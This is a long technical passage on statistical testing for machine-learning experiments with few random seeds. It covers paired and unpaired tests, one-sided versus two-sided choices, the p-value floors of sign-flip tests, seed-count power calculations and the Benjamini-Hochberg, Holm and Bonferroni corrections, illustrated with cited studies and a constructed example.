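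Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, studied how quickly such similarity disappears. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, then repeated the run with the same random choices, changing only one initial weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 points after one epoch and 10.42 points after three. Their final accuracies were close, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the two networks still differed. In another experiment with 100 runs per setting, networks that differed by one such change disagreed on almost as many test images as networks with entirely different seeds. Jordan later confirmed this result.

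These experiments measured only the spread between runs of one method, but they allow a rough estimate of the correlation between two methods that share seeds. If the seed fully determined a network's accuracy, runs that differ by one tiny change would all score the same, as Summers and Dinneen found for linear models. If the seed had no effect, such runs would vary as much as runs with fresh seeds. For the 14-layer network, the standard deviation was 0.21 points with one changed bit and 0.26 with everything random. The variance from one changed bit is about 65% of the total, so the correlation between two runs that share a seed would be the other 35%, or 0.35. The same calculation for their four other CIFAR-10 networks gives correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. All of these estimates are uncertain because each standard deviation has its own error and two real methods differ by far more than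 one bit.

Methods whose networks have different architectures cannot share initial weights, but they can still share data order and augmentation. In Jordan's 64-epoch runs, randomising only the initial weights gave almost the same spread as randomising everything, which implies a correlation of about 0.02 between runs that share order and augmentation. In 4-epoch runs the implied correlation is about a quarter.

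All these figures come from in-distribution test sets, and none of these experiments tested whether runs that share initial weights are more strongly correlated on shifted data. They could be if initial weights have a lasting effect on how a network treats unfamiliar inputs, as the theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests.

The evidence for high correlations comes from a different kind of system, a simulated economy in which 100 households learn how much to work and save while a government learns how to tax them. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained this simulation with and without a universal basic income under 22 shared seeds, for three different government goals. Across seeds, the outcomes with and without the basic income had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. When the government pursued both growth and equality, the estimated effect on income per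 person was close to zero with or without pairing, but the 95% interval was ten times as wide without it. For wealth inequality, only the paired interval excluded zero.

In Sharma's explanation, learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, the seed largely determines which one, and the basic income only adjusts policy within it. If that is right, the high correlations depend on a feature that image classifiers may not have, and Sharma notes that the correlation would be weaker if the seed had less control. The study covers one simulator and one intervention and reports no classification accuracies. It shows that pairing separately trained systems can help enormously, but Summers and Dinneen's networks are much closer to the models in a distribution-shift paper.

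Both situations can occur within one study. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) trains language agents under eight seeds and makes six comparisons in its main analysis. Four compare methods that train online, and two compare the effect of a single training update on the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). The paper treats all six as paired, and by the reasoning above, pairing should help most in the two that share a checkpoint.

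### What counts as a pair

The word "seed" does not always refer to a training run. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tests a fixed robot-control model with and without an intervention, and each seed sets the test scene. The pairing is sound because both runs use the same scene, but the result generalises to new scenes and not to newly trained models. Each seed also contributes three pairs, so the researchers rely on intervals computed by resampling whole seeds, which keeps the three pairs together.

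*IG-Search* (2026) presents a method for training language models to search for information. It averages scores over three seeds each for the method and the baseline, then runs a paired t-test over seven question-answering benchmarks. From p < 0.01, it concludes that the gains are not an artifact of seed variance. But this test measures whether the gain is consistent across benchmarks. All seven of the method's averages come from the same three training runs, so three lucky runs could raise all seven. The conclusion is probably still correct. The average scores were 0.430 for the method and 0.405 for the baseline, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.005 and 0.008, and an unpaired Welch test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01.

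### The cost of pairing

Sharma writes that pairing at zero correlation loses no efficiency compared with independent seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise advise researchers to pair when in doubt, because pairing initial weights across different architectures "would not hurt". At zero correlation, pairing leaves the variance of the estimated gain unchanged, but it reduces the test's degrees of freedom. Five pairs leave 4 degrees of freedom, while two independent groups of five leave up to 8. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires t to exceed 2.132 with 4 degrees of freedom and 1.860 with 8, so at zero correlation the paired test needs an observed gain about 15% larger.

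The penalty is 37% with three seeds but only 2% with Sharma's 22, so the claim is nearly true in that study. If both methods vary equally, making up for the lost degrees of freedom takes a correlation of about 0.24 with five seeds and about 0.47 with three. The correlations estimated from Summers and Dinneen's networks fall both above and below these values, so pairing a handful of seeds may neither help nor hurt much when the methods are trained separately from scratch. Pairing will usually be well worth it when comparing an adapted and an unadapted copy of one model.

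Researchers should choose between the paired and unpaired t-tests before they see the results, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false-positive rate. They should not base the choice on the correlation in their own data, because five pairs are too few to estimate it precisely. An observed correlation of 0.5 among five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.96.

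If the runs share seeds, the paired test is safer because it is valid whatever the correlation between paired runs. An unpaired test is too cautious when the correlation is positive and produces too many false positives when it is negative.

### Comparing with a single published score

Sometimes the baseline is a single number from an earlier paper, so there are no baseline runs to pair. A common solution is a one-sample t-test, which treats the published score as an exact constant and compares the new method's runs with it.

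Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, did this for a system that classifies requests to a language model and the model's responses as harmful or harmless. They trained models of three sizes with three seeds each, and compared each size with one fixed score of an earlier system, GuardReasoner. The score is F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false detections.

| Model size (parameters) | GuardReasoner's fixed score | Average gain | 95% interval | t |
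|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.67 | 1.21 | 0.80 to 1.62 | 12.63 |
| 3 billion | 82.52 | 1.76 | 1.28 to 2.25 | 15.58 |
| 8 billion | 83.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 1.25 | 14.12 |

All three gains are significant, with two-sided p-values of 0.0123 after a correction for three tests. Liu and colleagues state that they treat GuardReasoner's scores as fixed, so the standard error includes only the variation of their own method. Retraining GuardReasoner with another seed would give a somewhat different score, and the test leaves out that variation.

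As a rough estimate, suppose GuardReasoner varies between training runs as much as the new method does. If σ² is the variance of one run, the variance of the difference is σ²/3 + σ² instead of σ²/3. This is four times as large, so each t-statistic halves. The corrected p-values rise from 0.012 to about 0.048, which is barely significant.

The fixed reference is more defensible here than in most papers, because Liu and colleagues started training from those same GuardReasoner models. Their test is a reasonable way to check whether their additional training improves these particular models on these test sets. To claim that their procedure beats GuardReasoner's in general, they would have to train GuardReasoner several times and continue training from each copy, which would also give them natural pairs.

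The effect of a fixed reference is easier to see in set A. Suppose the researchers had run only the five adapted models and taken the baseline from a paper that reported a single run. With the same five adapted runs, the average gain would be 2.3 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002, if the paper had reported the run with 60.1%. If it had reported the run with 63.2%, the method would appear to lose 0.8 points.

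More seeds for the new method make this problem worse. If two equally good methods vary equally, and the baseline is a single run, a one-sample t-test with r runs inflates t by a factor of √(r + 1). At a nominal one-sided level of 0.05, the false-positive rate is 14% with three runs, 22% with five and about 35% with twenty. Extra runs make the estimate of the new method's average more precise but don't reduce the error in the single baseline run, so a difference caused by chance in the baseline is more likely to appear significant.

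When the baseline results come from an earlier paper, the best option is to rerun the baseline under the same seeds. If that is impossible but the paper reports a mean, a standard deviation and a number of runs, researchers can use those figures in Welch's test. If it reports only one score, they can state the gap but cannot soundly compute a p-value for it unless they know the baseline's spread from another source.

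Missing records can also make pairing impossible. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* compares two training pipelines on bird photographs. Both used the same test images, so their results could have been compared image by image, but the earlier pipeline had saved only overall scores. Saving every model's predictions, labelled by seed, takes little storage and avoids this problem.

### One-sided or two-sided

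A one-sided test has a lower threshold for detecting a gain than a two-sided test. At the 0.05 level, with set A's standard error, an average gain of 0.34 points would be significant in a one-sided test, while a two-sided test would require 0.44.

That suits researchers who only need to decide whether to adopt a method. *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* (2026), a paper on predicting who will respond to a treatment, also favours one-sided tests when researchers can anticipate the direction. It calls the two-sided alternative uninformative because "there is some difference" gives no direction. When researchers can't anticipate the direction, it suggests testing both one-sided hypotheses at half the significance level. This is as strict as the ordinary two-sided test, but it also identifies which method is better.

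The drawback of one-sided tests for gains is that harm can go unreported. In one experiment in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, the new method's accuracy was 0.46 points below the baseline's, with a two-sided 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.06, which is evidence of a loss even with three seeds. A one-sided test for gains would have given a p-value of about 0.98, and a paper reporting only "no significant improvement" would have hidden the loss. To tell readers where test-time adaptation is safe to use, a researcher therefore needs a test that can detect harm.

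The other objection is that readers can't see when the researchers chose the direction. Choosing it from the results doubles the false-positive rate, as in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, which used one-sided Welch tests at the 0.05 level but rejected equality in whichever direction the t-statistic pointed. That paper describes its procedure openly, so readers can correct for this by halving the threshold.

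A researcher can avoid this problem by writing down the direction before training any models or by learning it from separate data. *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* takes the second approach, using one part of the data to choose which one-sided hypothesis to test and another part to run the test. With training runs, this would mean using a few pilot seeds to choose the direction and fresh seeds for the test, which leaves few seeds for the test when there are only five in total.

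A compromise is to divide the 5% unequally, for example 4% for gains and 1% for harm. The paper *Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* discusses earlier proposals of this kind. With 4 degrees of freedom, a gain would need a t-statistic above 2.33, compared with 2.13 in the one-sided test and 2.78 in the two-sided test, and a loss would need one below −3.75. Researchers could then report a loss, but only if it was large or very consistent.

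Researchers can report the t-statistic, the degrees of freedom and an interval for the gain, so that readers can work out the p-value for either a one-sided or a two-sided test. The interval has to match the test. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level corresponds to a 90% interval. A result with a one-sided p-value of 0.03 is significant at that level, but its 95% interval includes zero, which can look contradictory. On set A, the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion. The one-sided p-value of 0.0057 is below 0.05, 0.04 and 0.025, and both the 90% interval, from 0.36 to 1.04 points, and the 95% interval exclude zero.

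## What goes wrong with three to five seeds, and how many are needed

The p-value of 0.0057 for set A is correct only if the five paired differences meet the t-test's assumptions. They must be independent and come from the same distribution, which must be normal, a symmetric bell curve in which values far from the mean are very rare. Researchers can ensure independence and a common distribution by giving every pair of runs a fresh seed and the same training recipe. They can't ensure normality this way, because it depends on how the gain varies from one training run to the next.

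The t-test's normality assumption matters less as the number of seeds grows, because the average of many independent values is close to normal even when the values themselves are not. With five seeds, the average can still be far from normal. The test also divides the average by a standard deviation, which non-normal values can distort.

### Shifted accuracy can fall into two groups

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned CLIP models to decide whether two objects in a picture are the same or different. They trained each model on one kind of object and tested it on three other kinds. The model that generalised best, a vision transformer trained on random squiggles, had a median accuracy over five seeds of between 96.7% and 99.1% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs. But one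 of the five seeds did substantially worse on all three. The second-best model, a convolutional network trained on handwritten characters, had two such seeds out of five. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the random batches of training examples.

The median hides such failures, because two of five runs can collapse without changing it much. The t-test uses the mean, which collapsed runs affect strongly.

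Five seeds also give little idea of how common the failures are. One failure in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. If 20% of all seeds fail, a sample of five will contain no failures 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a sample of three will contain none 51% of the time. A normality test can't help, because it uses only the same five values.

One failed seed can make a real gain statistically insignificant. Suppose that in the constructed example the model from seed 3 had collapsed on test set A and adaptation had restored its accuracy, for a gain of 11 points instead of 1.1. The average gain would rise from 0.70 to 2.68 points, but t would fall from 4.43 to 1.29 and the one-sided p-value would rise from 0.0057 to 0.13, because the outlier multiplies the mean by about 4 and the standard deviation by about 13. If that seed's gain kept growing, t would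 approach 1, however consistent the other four gains were.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) had a similar problem with a different kind of test. Nugent and Deng trained networks to estimate the orientation of surfaces in computer-generated images, then searched for the scene on which each network did worst. Four of the five seeds for their method had worst-case errors between 19.1° and 28.3°, and the fifth had 44.3°. The average was 27°, against 37° to 51° for the four baselines, but three of the four comparisons were not significant, with p-values from 0.056 to 0.15. In a replication with 15 seeds, the average was again 27° and two seeds exceeded 40°, but every comparison had a p-value of 0.002 or less.

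A simulation based on their results explains the difference. If a baseline's error were 1.5 times that of the new method, their test would have a 33% chance of detecting the improvement with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

A sample that misses the failures can produce a false positive. Suppose a method gains 0.5 points, give or take 0.1, on 80% of seeds and loses 2 points on the other 20%. Its average gain over all seeds is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, so the null hypothesis is true. But in about 33% of five-seed experiments, all the seeds will be good ones and the t-test will show a significant gain, so the false-positive rate is about 33% instead of 5%.

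### The sign-flip test and its smallest p-value

The sign-flip test assumes symmetry rather than normality. If the new method makes no difference of any kind, the two accuracies for a seed are interchangeable, so a paired difference of +0.9 could just as easily have been −0.9. With five seeds, there are then 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways to assign plus and minus signs to the differences. The one-sided p-value is the fraction of these 32 assignments whose mean is at least as large as the observed mean.

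On set A all five differences are positive, so no other assignment of signs gives a mean as large, and the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. The coin-toss test gives the same p-value for five wins out of five, but the two tests differ when a seed loses, because the sign-flip test also uses the sizes of the differences. If seed 2 had lost 0.2 points instead of gaining 0.2, two of the 32 means would be at least as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.063. If seed 3 had lost 1.1 points instead of gaining 1.1, nine would be, for a p-value of 0.28. The coin-toss test gives 0.19 in both cases.

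A sign-flip test can never produce a p-value below 1/2ⁿ with n seeds, or 2/2ⁿ if it is two-sided.

| Seeds | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With three or four seeds, no gain is significant at the 0.05 level, however large it is. With five, a one-sided test can reach significance only if every seed improves. Correcting for six test sets can require a p-value as small as 0.0083, which takes at least seven seeds.

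The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common alternative to the t-test, has the same minimum p-value. It ranks the differences by absolute size and sums the ranks of the positive ones, so the most extreme outcome is again that all n differences are positive. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* includes this test for completeness but notes that it can't reach significance at 0.05 with three seeds, and relies on the t-test instead.

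*Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* contains an extreme example. It uses a two-sided test that counts only the signs of the differences and has the same floor, which is 0.25 for three seeds. In one setting, its method skipped 57.7 percentage points more of the backward passes than ordinary training did, with a 95% interval from 57.6 to 57.8 over three seeds. The p-value was 0.25, the same as for a 0.18-point loss in accuracy whose interval, −0.59 to 0.23, included zero.

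The t-test has no minimum p-value. For set A it gives 0.0057, less than a fifth of the sign-flip test's 0.031, and the difference comes entirely from assuming that gains are normally distributed. If they are, five values as consistent as these are stronger evidence than their signs alone. Otherwise, or if the distribution is unknown, 0.031 is the safer figure.

The sign-flip test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. The method that gains a little on 80% of seeds and loses a lot on the rest violates this assumption, because its average gain is zero but its distribution is lopsided. Researchers using the sign-flip test would conclude that it was an improvement whenever all five seeds were good, so they would also be wrong 33% of the time. No test on five differences can detect a failure that doesn't occur in any of the five.

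### A rule that three seeds can never satisfy

Du proposed a strict protocol for researchers who can do only a few runs. They train the baseline and the new method with the same seeds and compute the paired differences. They may claim a significant improvement only if a 95% bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the differences with replacement, lies entirely above zero and a two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05.

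Du tried the protocol with three seeds on three data sets: CIFAR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, and a collection of news headlines. Six of the eight comparisons added techniques meant to produce a small gain, and the average gains ranged from 0.64 to 1.82 points. The other two compared a method with itself. No gain was significant under the protocol.

That outcome was inevitable, because with three seeds the sign-flip test's two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25. Even a gain of 50 points on every seed would have failed. Five of the six gains reached this minimum, with reported p-values of 0.24 or 0.25. The values of 0.24 arise because Du drew the sign patterns at random instead of listing all eight.

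Du writes that the protocol can detect moderate gains with reasonable power from five seeds. But the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five seeds is 0.0625, which is too high to pass, so the protocol needs at least six seeds unless the random sign patterns happen to give a lower value. With six, a gain passes only if every seed improves. If the true gain equals the standard deviation of the paired differences, that happens only 35% of the time.

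The two comparisons of a method with itself can't show how often the protocol produces false positives either. Both runs in each pair used the same code and seed, so every difference in accuracy was exactly zero. Differences between equally good methods normally scatter around zero. To measure the false positive rate, Du would have had to compare runs of the same method under different seeds.

There is still good reason for caution with three seeds. A method with no real effect improves on all three seeds one time in eight. The bootstrap interval then lies above zero, because every resampled mean is an average of positive numbers. The interval alone therefore gives false positives at least 12.5% of the time, instead of the 2.5% expected from a 95% interval. Du presents the protocol as a safeguard against claims of this kind, and adds that researchers should also weigh the size of a gain,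 the computation it requires and its practical use.

The protocol can't distinguish good methods from useless ones. If the six intended gains were real, it missed all six. The strongest case was on news headlines with two added techniques, where the average gain was 1.03 points and the interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20. If the endpoints are the smallest and largest of the three gains, the third was 1.13, and a paired t-test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. Researchers with three seeds would inform readers better by reporting all three gains and stating that three seeds are too few for a sign-flip test.

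### How often tests with few seeds go wrong

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured both kinds of error in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. They first compared two copies of the same program on a simulated running robot, with five seeds each. Welch's t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference also excluded zero.

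To find out how often this happens, they repeatedly split 42 runs of a single algorithm into two random groups and tested for a difference each time. With small groups, the bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time, twice its nominal rate of 5%. Welch's t-test was closer, at slightly above 5% with five seeds per group, although the results appeared to fall into two clusters. Random splitting helps the t-test because both groups come from the same distribution, which makes the difference between them symmetric even when the results are not. The lopsided gains in the earlier example lack this symmetry, so the t-test may be less accurate there.

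False negatives were far more common. Colas and colleagues next compared two versions of the algorithm that did differ, with average scores of 3,523 and 4,905 over five seeds. Welch's t-test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that, if the observed difference was the true one, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds per version and 19% of the time with ten. They then ran ten seeds per version and got a p-value of 0.0037.

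### Calculating the number of seeds

Researchers can do this calculation before they train anything. Let s be the standard deviation of the paired differences, d the smallest true gain they want to detect, and n the number of seeds. The average of n differences has a standard error of s/√n. For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, and treating s as known, the average is significant if it exceeds

1.645 × s/√n,

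because a normal variable lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its mean 5% of the time. If the true gain is d, the observed average varies around d with the same standard error, and it exceeds d − 0.842 × s/√n with a probability of 80%. The test therefore has a power of 80% when these two points coincide, at d = (1.645 + 0.842) × s/√n. Solving for n gives

n = 6.18 (s/d)².

In practice researchers estimate s from the same few seeds, so the t-test uses a higher critical value. Adding 1.645²/2, or about 1.4 seeds, and rounding up gives a good approximation to the exact number needed. If a correction for six tests requires a p-value of at most 0.0083, then 2.394 replaces 1.645, the constant rises from 6.18 to 10.5, and the number of seeds to add rises to about 2.9. The table gives the results for a true gain of 0.5 points.

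| Standard deviation of the paired differences (points) | 6.18 (s/d)² | Seeds for one test at 0.05 | Seeds at the strictest threshold for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 24.7 | 27 | 45 |
| 3 | 222.6 | 224 | 380 |

Halving the gain or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of seeds needed, before the correction. All three rows are realistic for shifted data. The standard deviation across Jordan's networks was 0.257 points on sketches, so paired differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points if the two methods' results were modestly correlated. On the tumour slides of Koh and colleagues, the standard deviation was 6.4 points. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs, the differences would have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and detecting a gain of half a point would take more than 200 seeds.

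Researchers who can run only a fixed number of seeds can calculate the smallest gain they are likely to detect. A one-sided t-test has 80% power only for gains of at least 1.36 times s with five seeds, or 2.3 times s with three. If set A's standard deviation of 0.354 points is right, five seeds have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.48 points, and three seeds have the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.81. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* used three seeds, which could detect only accuracy differences of about four points or more. None of its 48 comparisons with an ordinary way of sampling training examples was significant after correction, but gains of one or two points could have gone undetected.

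The formula's weak point is s, which researchers usually estimate from a pilot study, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate. Colas and colleagues found that a standard deviation calculated from five runs is too low on average, and that an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. By their calculation, a researcher who makes that error when looking for a difference of 0.9 standard deviations would plan for 7 seeds instead of 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, more than most papers use for their final results, and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula gives.

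Set A has the same problem. Even if its five differences are normally distributed, they are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.21 to 1.02 points. To detect a gain of 0.5 points, researchers would need 3 seeds if the true value is 0.21 and 27 if it is 1.02. Without a larger pilot, they can calculate n for a pessimistic value of s or use s from earlier experiments on the same test set.

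### A worked case with 60 runs

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, had a better basis for calculating how many seeds are needed. The experiment compared two agents, one with a memory and one without, that search for a red ball on small grid maps they can only partly see. Reveron-Fonseca trained each agent with 30 seeds, tested every run on the same 64 maps, and repeated the test three times to separate real differences between runs from evaluation noise. A two-sided paired test at 80% power would need 3 seeds to detect a gap of 20 percentage points in success rate, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points.

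The first of these figures is too low because the formula uses the normal distribution without a small-sample correction. The seed counts imply that the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 11.6 points. With that spread, a two-sided t-test on three seeds would detect a 20-point gap only about 38% of the time, and five seeds are needed to reach 80%. The correction matters much less for the other two figures, which rise to about 13 and 45 seeds.

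More evaluation was a poor substitute for more seeds. Testing each trained agent three times instead of once reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation came from real differences between training runs. Repeated evaluation mattered more for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. It changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, and detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful agents would take 93 seeds instead of 11. Reducing accuracy on a shifted test set to a pass or a fail would probably cause a similar loss of power.

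The number of test maps limits how much precision more seeds can add. Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds to estimate the gap between the two agents to within 5 points on the same 64 maps, and 178 seeds to do so for new maps of the same kind. No number of seeds would give that precision for the success rate of the agent without memory on new maps, because the choice of 64 maps alone contributes an uncertainty of more than 7 points. The maps correspond to the test examples in a distribution-shift experiment.

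These seed counts come from one task and two small networks, and they don't carry over to image classifiers. Reveron-Fonseca suggests running a short pilot with repeated evaluations to find out whether to spend the budget on seeds, test examples or evaluations.

### Why significant gains from few seeds are too large

Low power also distorts the gains that a test does detect. Suppose a method has a true gain of 0.2 points and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. With five seeds, if the estimated standard deviation is accurate, the average gain must exceed 2.132 × 0.5/√5, or about 0.48 points, to be significant, which is more than twice the true gain. The result can be significant only if the five seeds happen to favour the method or their differences vary unusually little.

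The table shows the consequences for a one-sided t-test at the 0.05 level, assuming the differences are normally distributed. The last column gives the average gain among the experiments that reach significance.

| Seeds | Power | Average significant gain (points; the true gain is 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 19% | 0.47 |
| 20 | 53% | 0.28 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.23 |

The average gain over all experiments, significant or not, would be 0.2 in every row. Keeping only the significant ones exaggerates the gain. If many groups test methods like this one with five seeds and publish only their successes, readers will see gains of nearly half a point, even if every published test was done correctly.

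The exaggerated gain also misleads the next researcher who plans an experiment. Someone who puts the reported gain of 0.47 points into the formula will conclude that 9 seeds are enough, but the true gain of 0.2 points requires 40. With 9 seeds the power is about 30%, so the replication will probably fail, and the method may look worthless despite its small effect. It is safer to set d to the smallest gain that would matter in practice, and to estimate the gain again from fresh seeds and report that estimate whether or not it is significant.

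## Correcting for several comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The table gives the paired differences, in percentage points, for all six shifted test sets in the constructed example, with a one-sided paired t-test on each.

| Test set | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | t | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 4.43 | 0.0057 |
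| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 3.65 | 0.0109 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.35 | 0.0393 |
| D | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 0.0610 |
| E | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.366 |
| F | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.60 | −5.48 | 0.997 |

Without a correction, the gains on A, B and C are significant at the 0.05 level. The average gain on D is larger than on B or C, but it varies too much between seeds to be significant. How many gains remain significant after a correction depends on what the researchers want the correction to guarantee.

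### Two error rates

A family is the set of comparisons that researchers correct together, here the six tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. If a procedure keeps this rate at 5%, at most 5% of experiments like this one will produce any false gains.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If R is the number of significant results and V the number of false ones among them, then

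FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the experiment. The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when nothing is significant.

Controlling the FDR suits studies that run thousands of tests. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of 20,000 genes. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, the simplest correction requires each gene to have a p-value below 2.5 in a million, a threshold most real effects would miss. A biologist who will check every candidate in the laboratory may prefer a list of 400 genes with about 20 expected false positives.

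If there are no real gains, the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the family-wise error rate, because every significant result is then false and the share of false results is 1 whenever anything is significant. Once some gains are real, controlling the FDR is the weaker guarantee. The FDR is also an average over experiments, so it doesn't measure the share of false results in a particular list. This matters for short lists. If every experiment produced two significant gains, an FDR of 5% would allow one of the two to be false in 10% of experiments.

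### The procedure on the six test sets

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, published in 1995, controls the FDR at a chosen level α, usually 0.05. For m tests, it has four steps.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to m.
2. Give the p-value with rank i the threshold i × α/m.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant. If no p-value meets its threshold, declare nothing.

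The next table shows these steps applied to the six sets. Its last three columns contain adjusted p-values for BH and for two procedures that control the family-wise error rate, Holm and Bonferroni.

| Rank | Test set | p-value | BH threshold | Adjusted, BH | Adjusted, Holm | Adjusted, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.0057 | 0.0083 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 2 | B | 0.0109 | 0.0167 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.065 |
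| 3 | C | 0.0393 | 0.0250 | 0.079 | 0.157 | 0.236 |
| 4 | D | 0.0610 | 0.0333 | 0.091 | 0.183 | 0.366 |
| 5 | E | 0.366 | 0.0417 | 0.439 | 0.732 | 1 |
| 6 | F | 0.997 | 0.0500 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 1 |

The largest rank that meets its threshold is 2, so A and B pass and C doesn't.

Step 3 uses the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, so stopping at the first p-value above its threshold is a mistake. Suppose adaptation had worked better on D and E, with p-values of 0.0395 and 0.0400. E has rank 5 and a threshold of 0.0417, so it would pass. C and D would also pass, although each is above its own threshold. The BH cutoff rises as more results are significant.

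Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines the adjusted p-value as the smallest α at which a procedure would still declare the result significant. For BH, researchers multiply each p-value by m/i, where i is its rank, and use a later result's product if it is smaller. The product is 0.0057 × 6 = 0.034 for A and 0.0109 × 3 = 0.033 for B. Any α that makes B significant also makes A significant, so both have an adjusted p-value of 0.033. The R function `p.adjust` does this calculation.

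Many papers call the adjusted p-value a q-value. B's value of 0.033 means that B would be on the list if the researchers had set the FDR at 3.3%. It is not the probability that B's gain is false.

### Why the share of false gains stays below 5%

When the tests are independent, a short argument shows that BH controls the FDR. The version here follows one of the proofs collected for newcomers in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022).

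Let m₀ be the number of test sets on which the method brings no gain, and let i be one of these sets. If the procedure declares i significant, i adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries; otherwise it adds nothing. The FDR is therefore the sum of the expected values of these contributions over the m₀ sets.

Let Rᵢ be the number of significant results when we replace the p-value of i with zero and run BH again.

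- If i was significant to begin with, Rᵢ equals R. Lowering a p-value that had already passed doesn't change which rank is the last to meet its threshold.
- Rᵢ depends only on the other p-values. If the tests are independent, it says nothing about the original p-value of i.

Suppose Rᵢ is r. Then i is significant exactly when its original p-value is at most rα/m. A p-value from a test with no gain falls below any cut-off c with probability c, so this happens with probability rα/m. When it happens, i adds 1/r to the false share. The expected contribution is

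(1/r) × (rα/m) = α/m.

The r cancels, so the contribution is the same however many results are significant. The m₀ sets together give

FDR = α × m₀/m,

which is never more than α. If adaptation brings no gain on three of the six sets, the FDR is 2.5%. It is lower still if adaptation does harm on some of them, because harm makes small one-sided p-values rarer.

The six tests in the constructed example are not independent, because they all use the same five trained models. BH's guarantee also holds for some forms of positive dependence, but *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) reports that it can fail for correlated two-sided tests. A stricter correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds for any dependence.

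The proof also assumes that the p-values are valid. *Tacet* (2026), which presents a programming language that tracks statistical claims, shows how little a correction helps when they aren't. One of its data sets is a leaderboard for SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems. When the analysis treats every problem as independent evidence, 6,467 of 8,911 comparisons are significant even after Bonferroni, the strictest correction tested. In simulated leaderboards where no system was better than any other, treating the problems as independent made every correction exceed its intended error rate. Similarly, if a lopsided distribution of gains across seeds gives the t-test a false-positive rate of 33%, BH does not fix the resulting p-values.

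### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/m. The expected number of false positives is then at most m × α/m = α, and the probability of at least one can't exceed that number. With six tests the threshold is 0.0083, and only A passes.

Holm's procedure starts the same way but relaxes the threshold after each success. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. A passes its threshold of 0.0083. B's p-value of 0.0109 is just above its threshold of 0.0100, so the procedure stops there.

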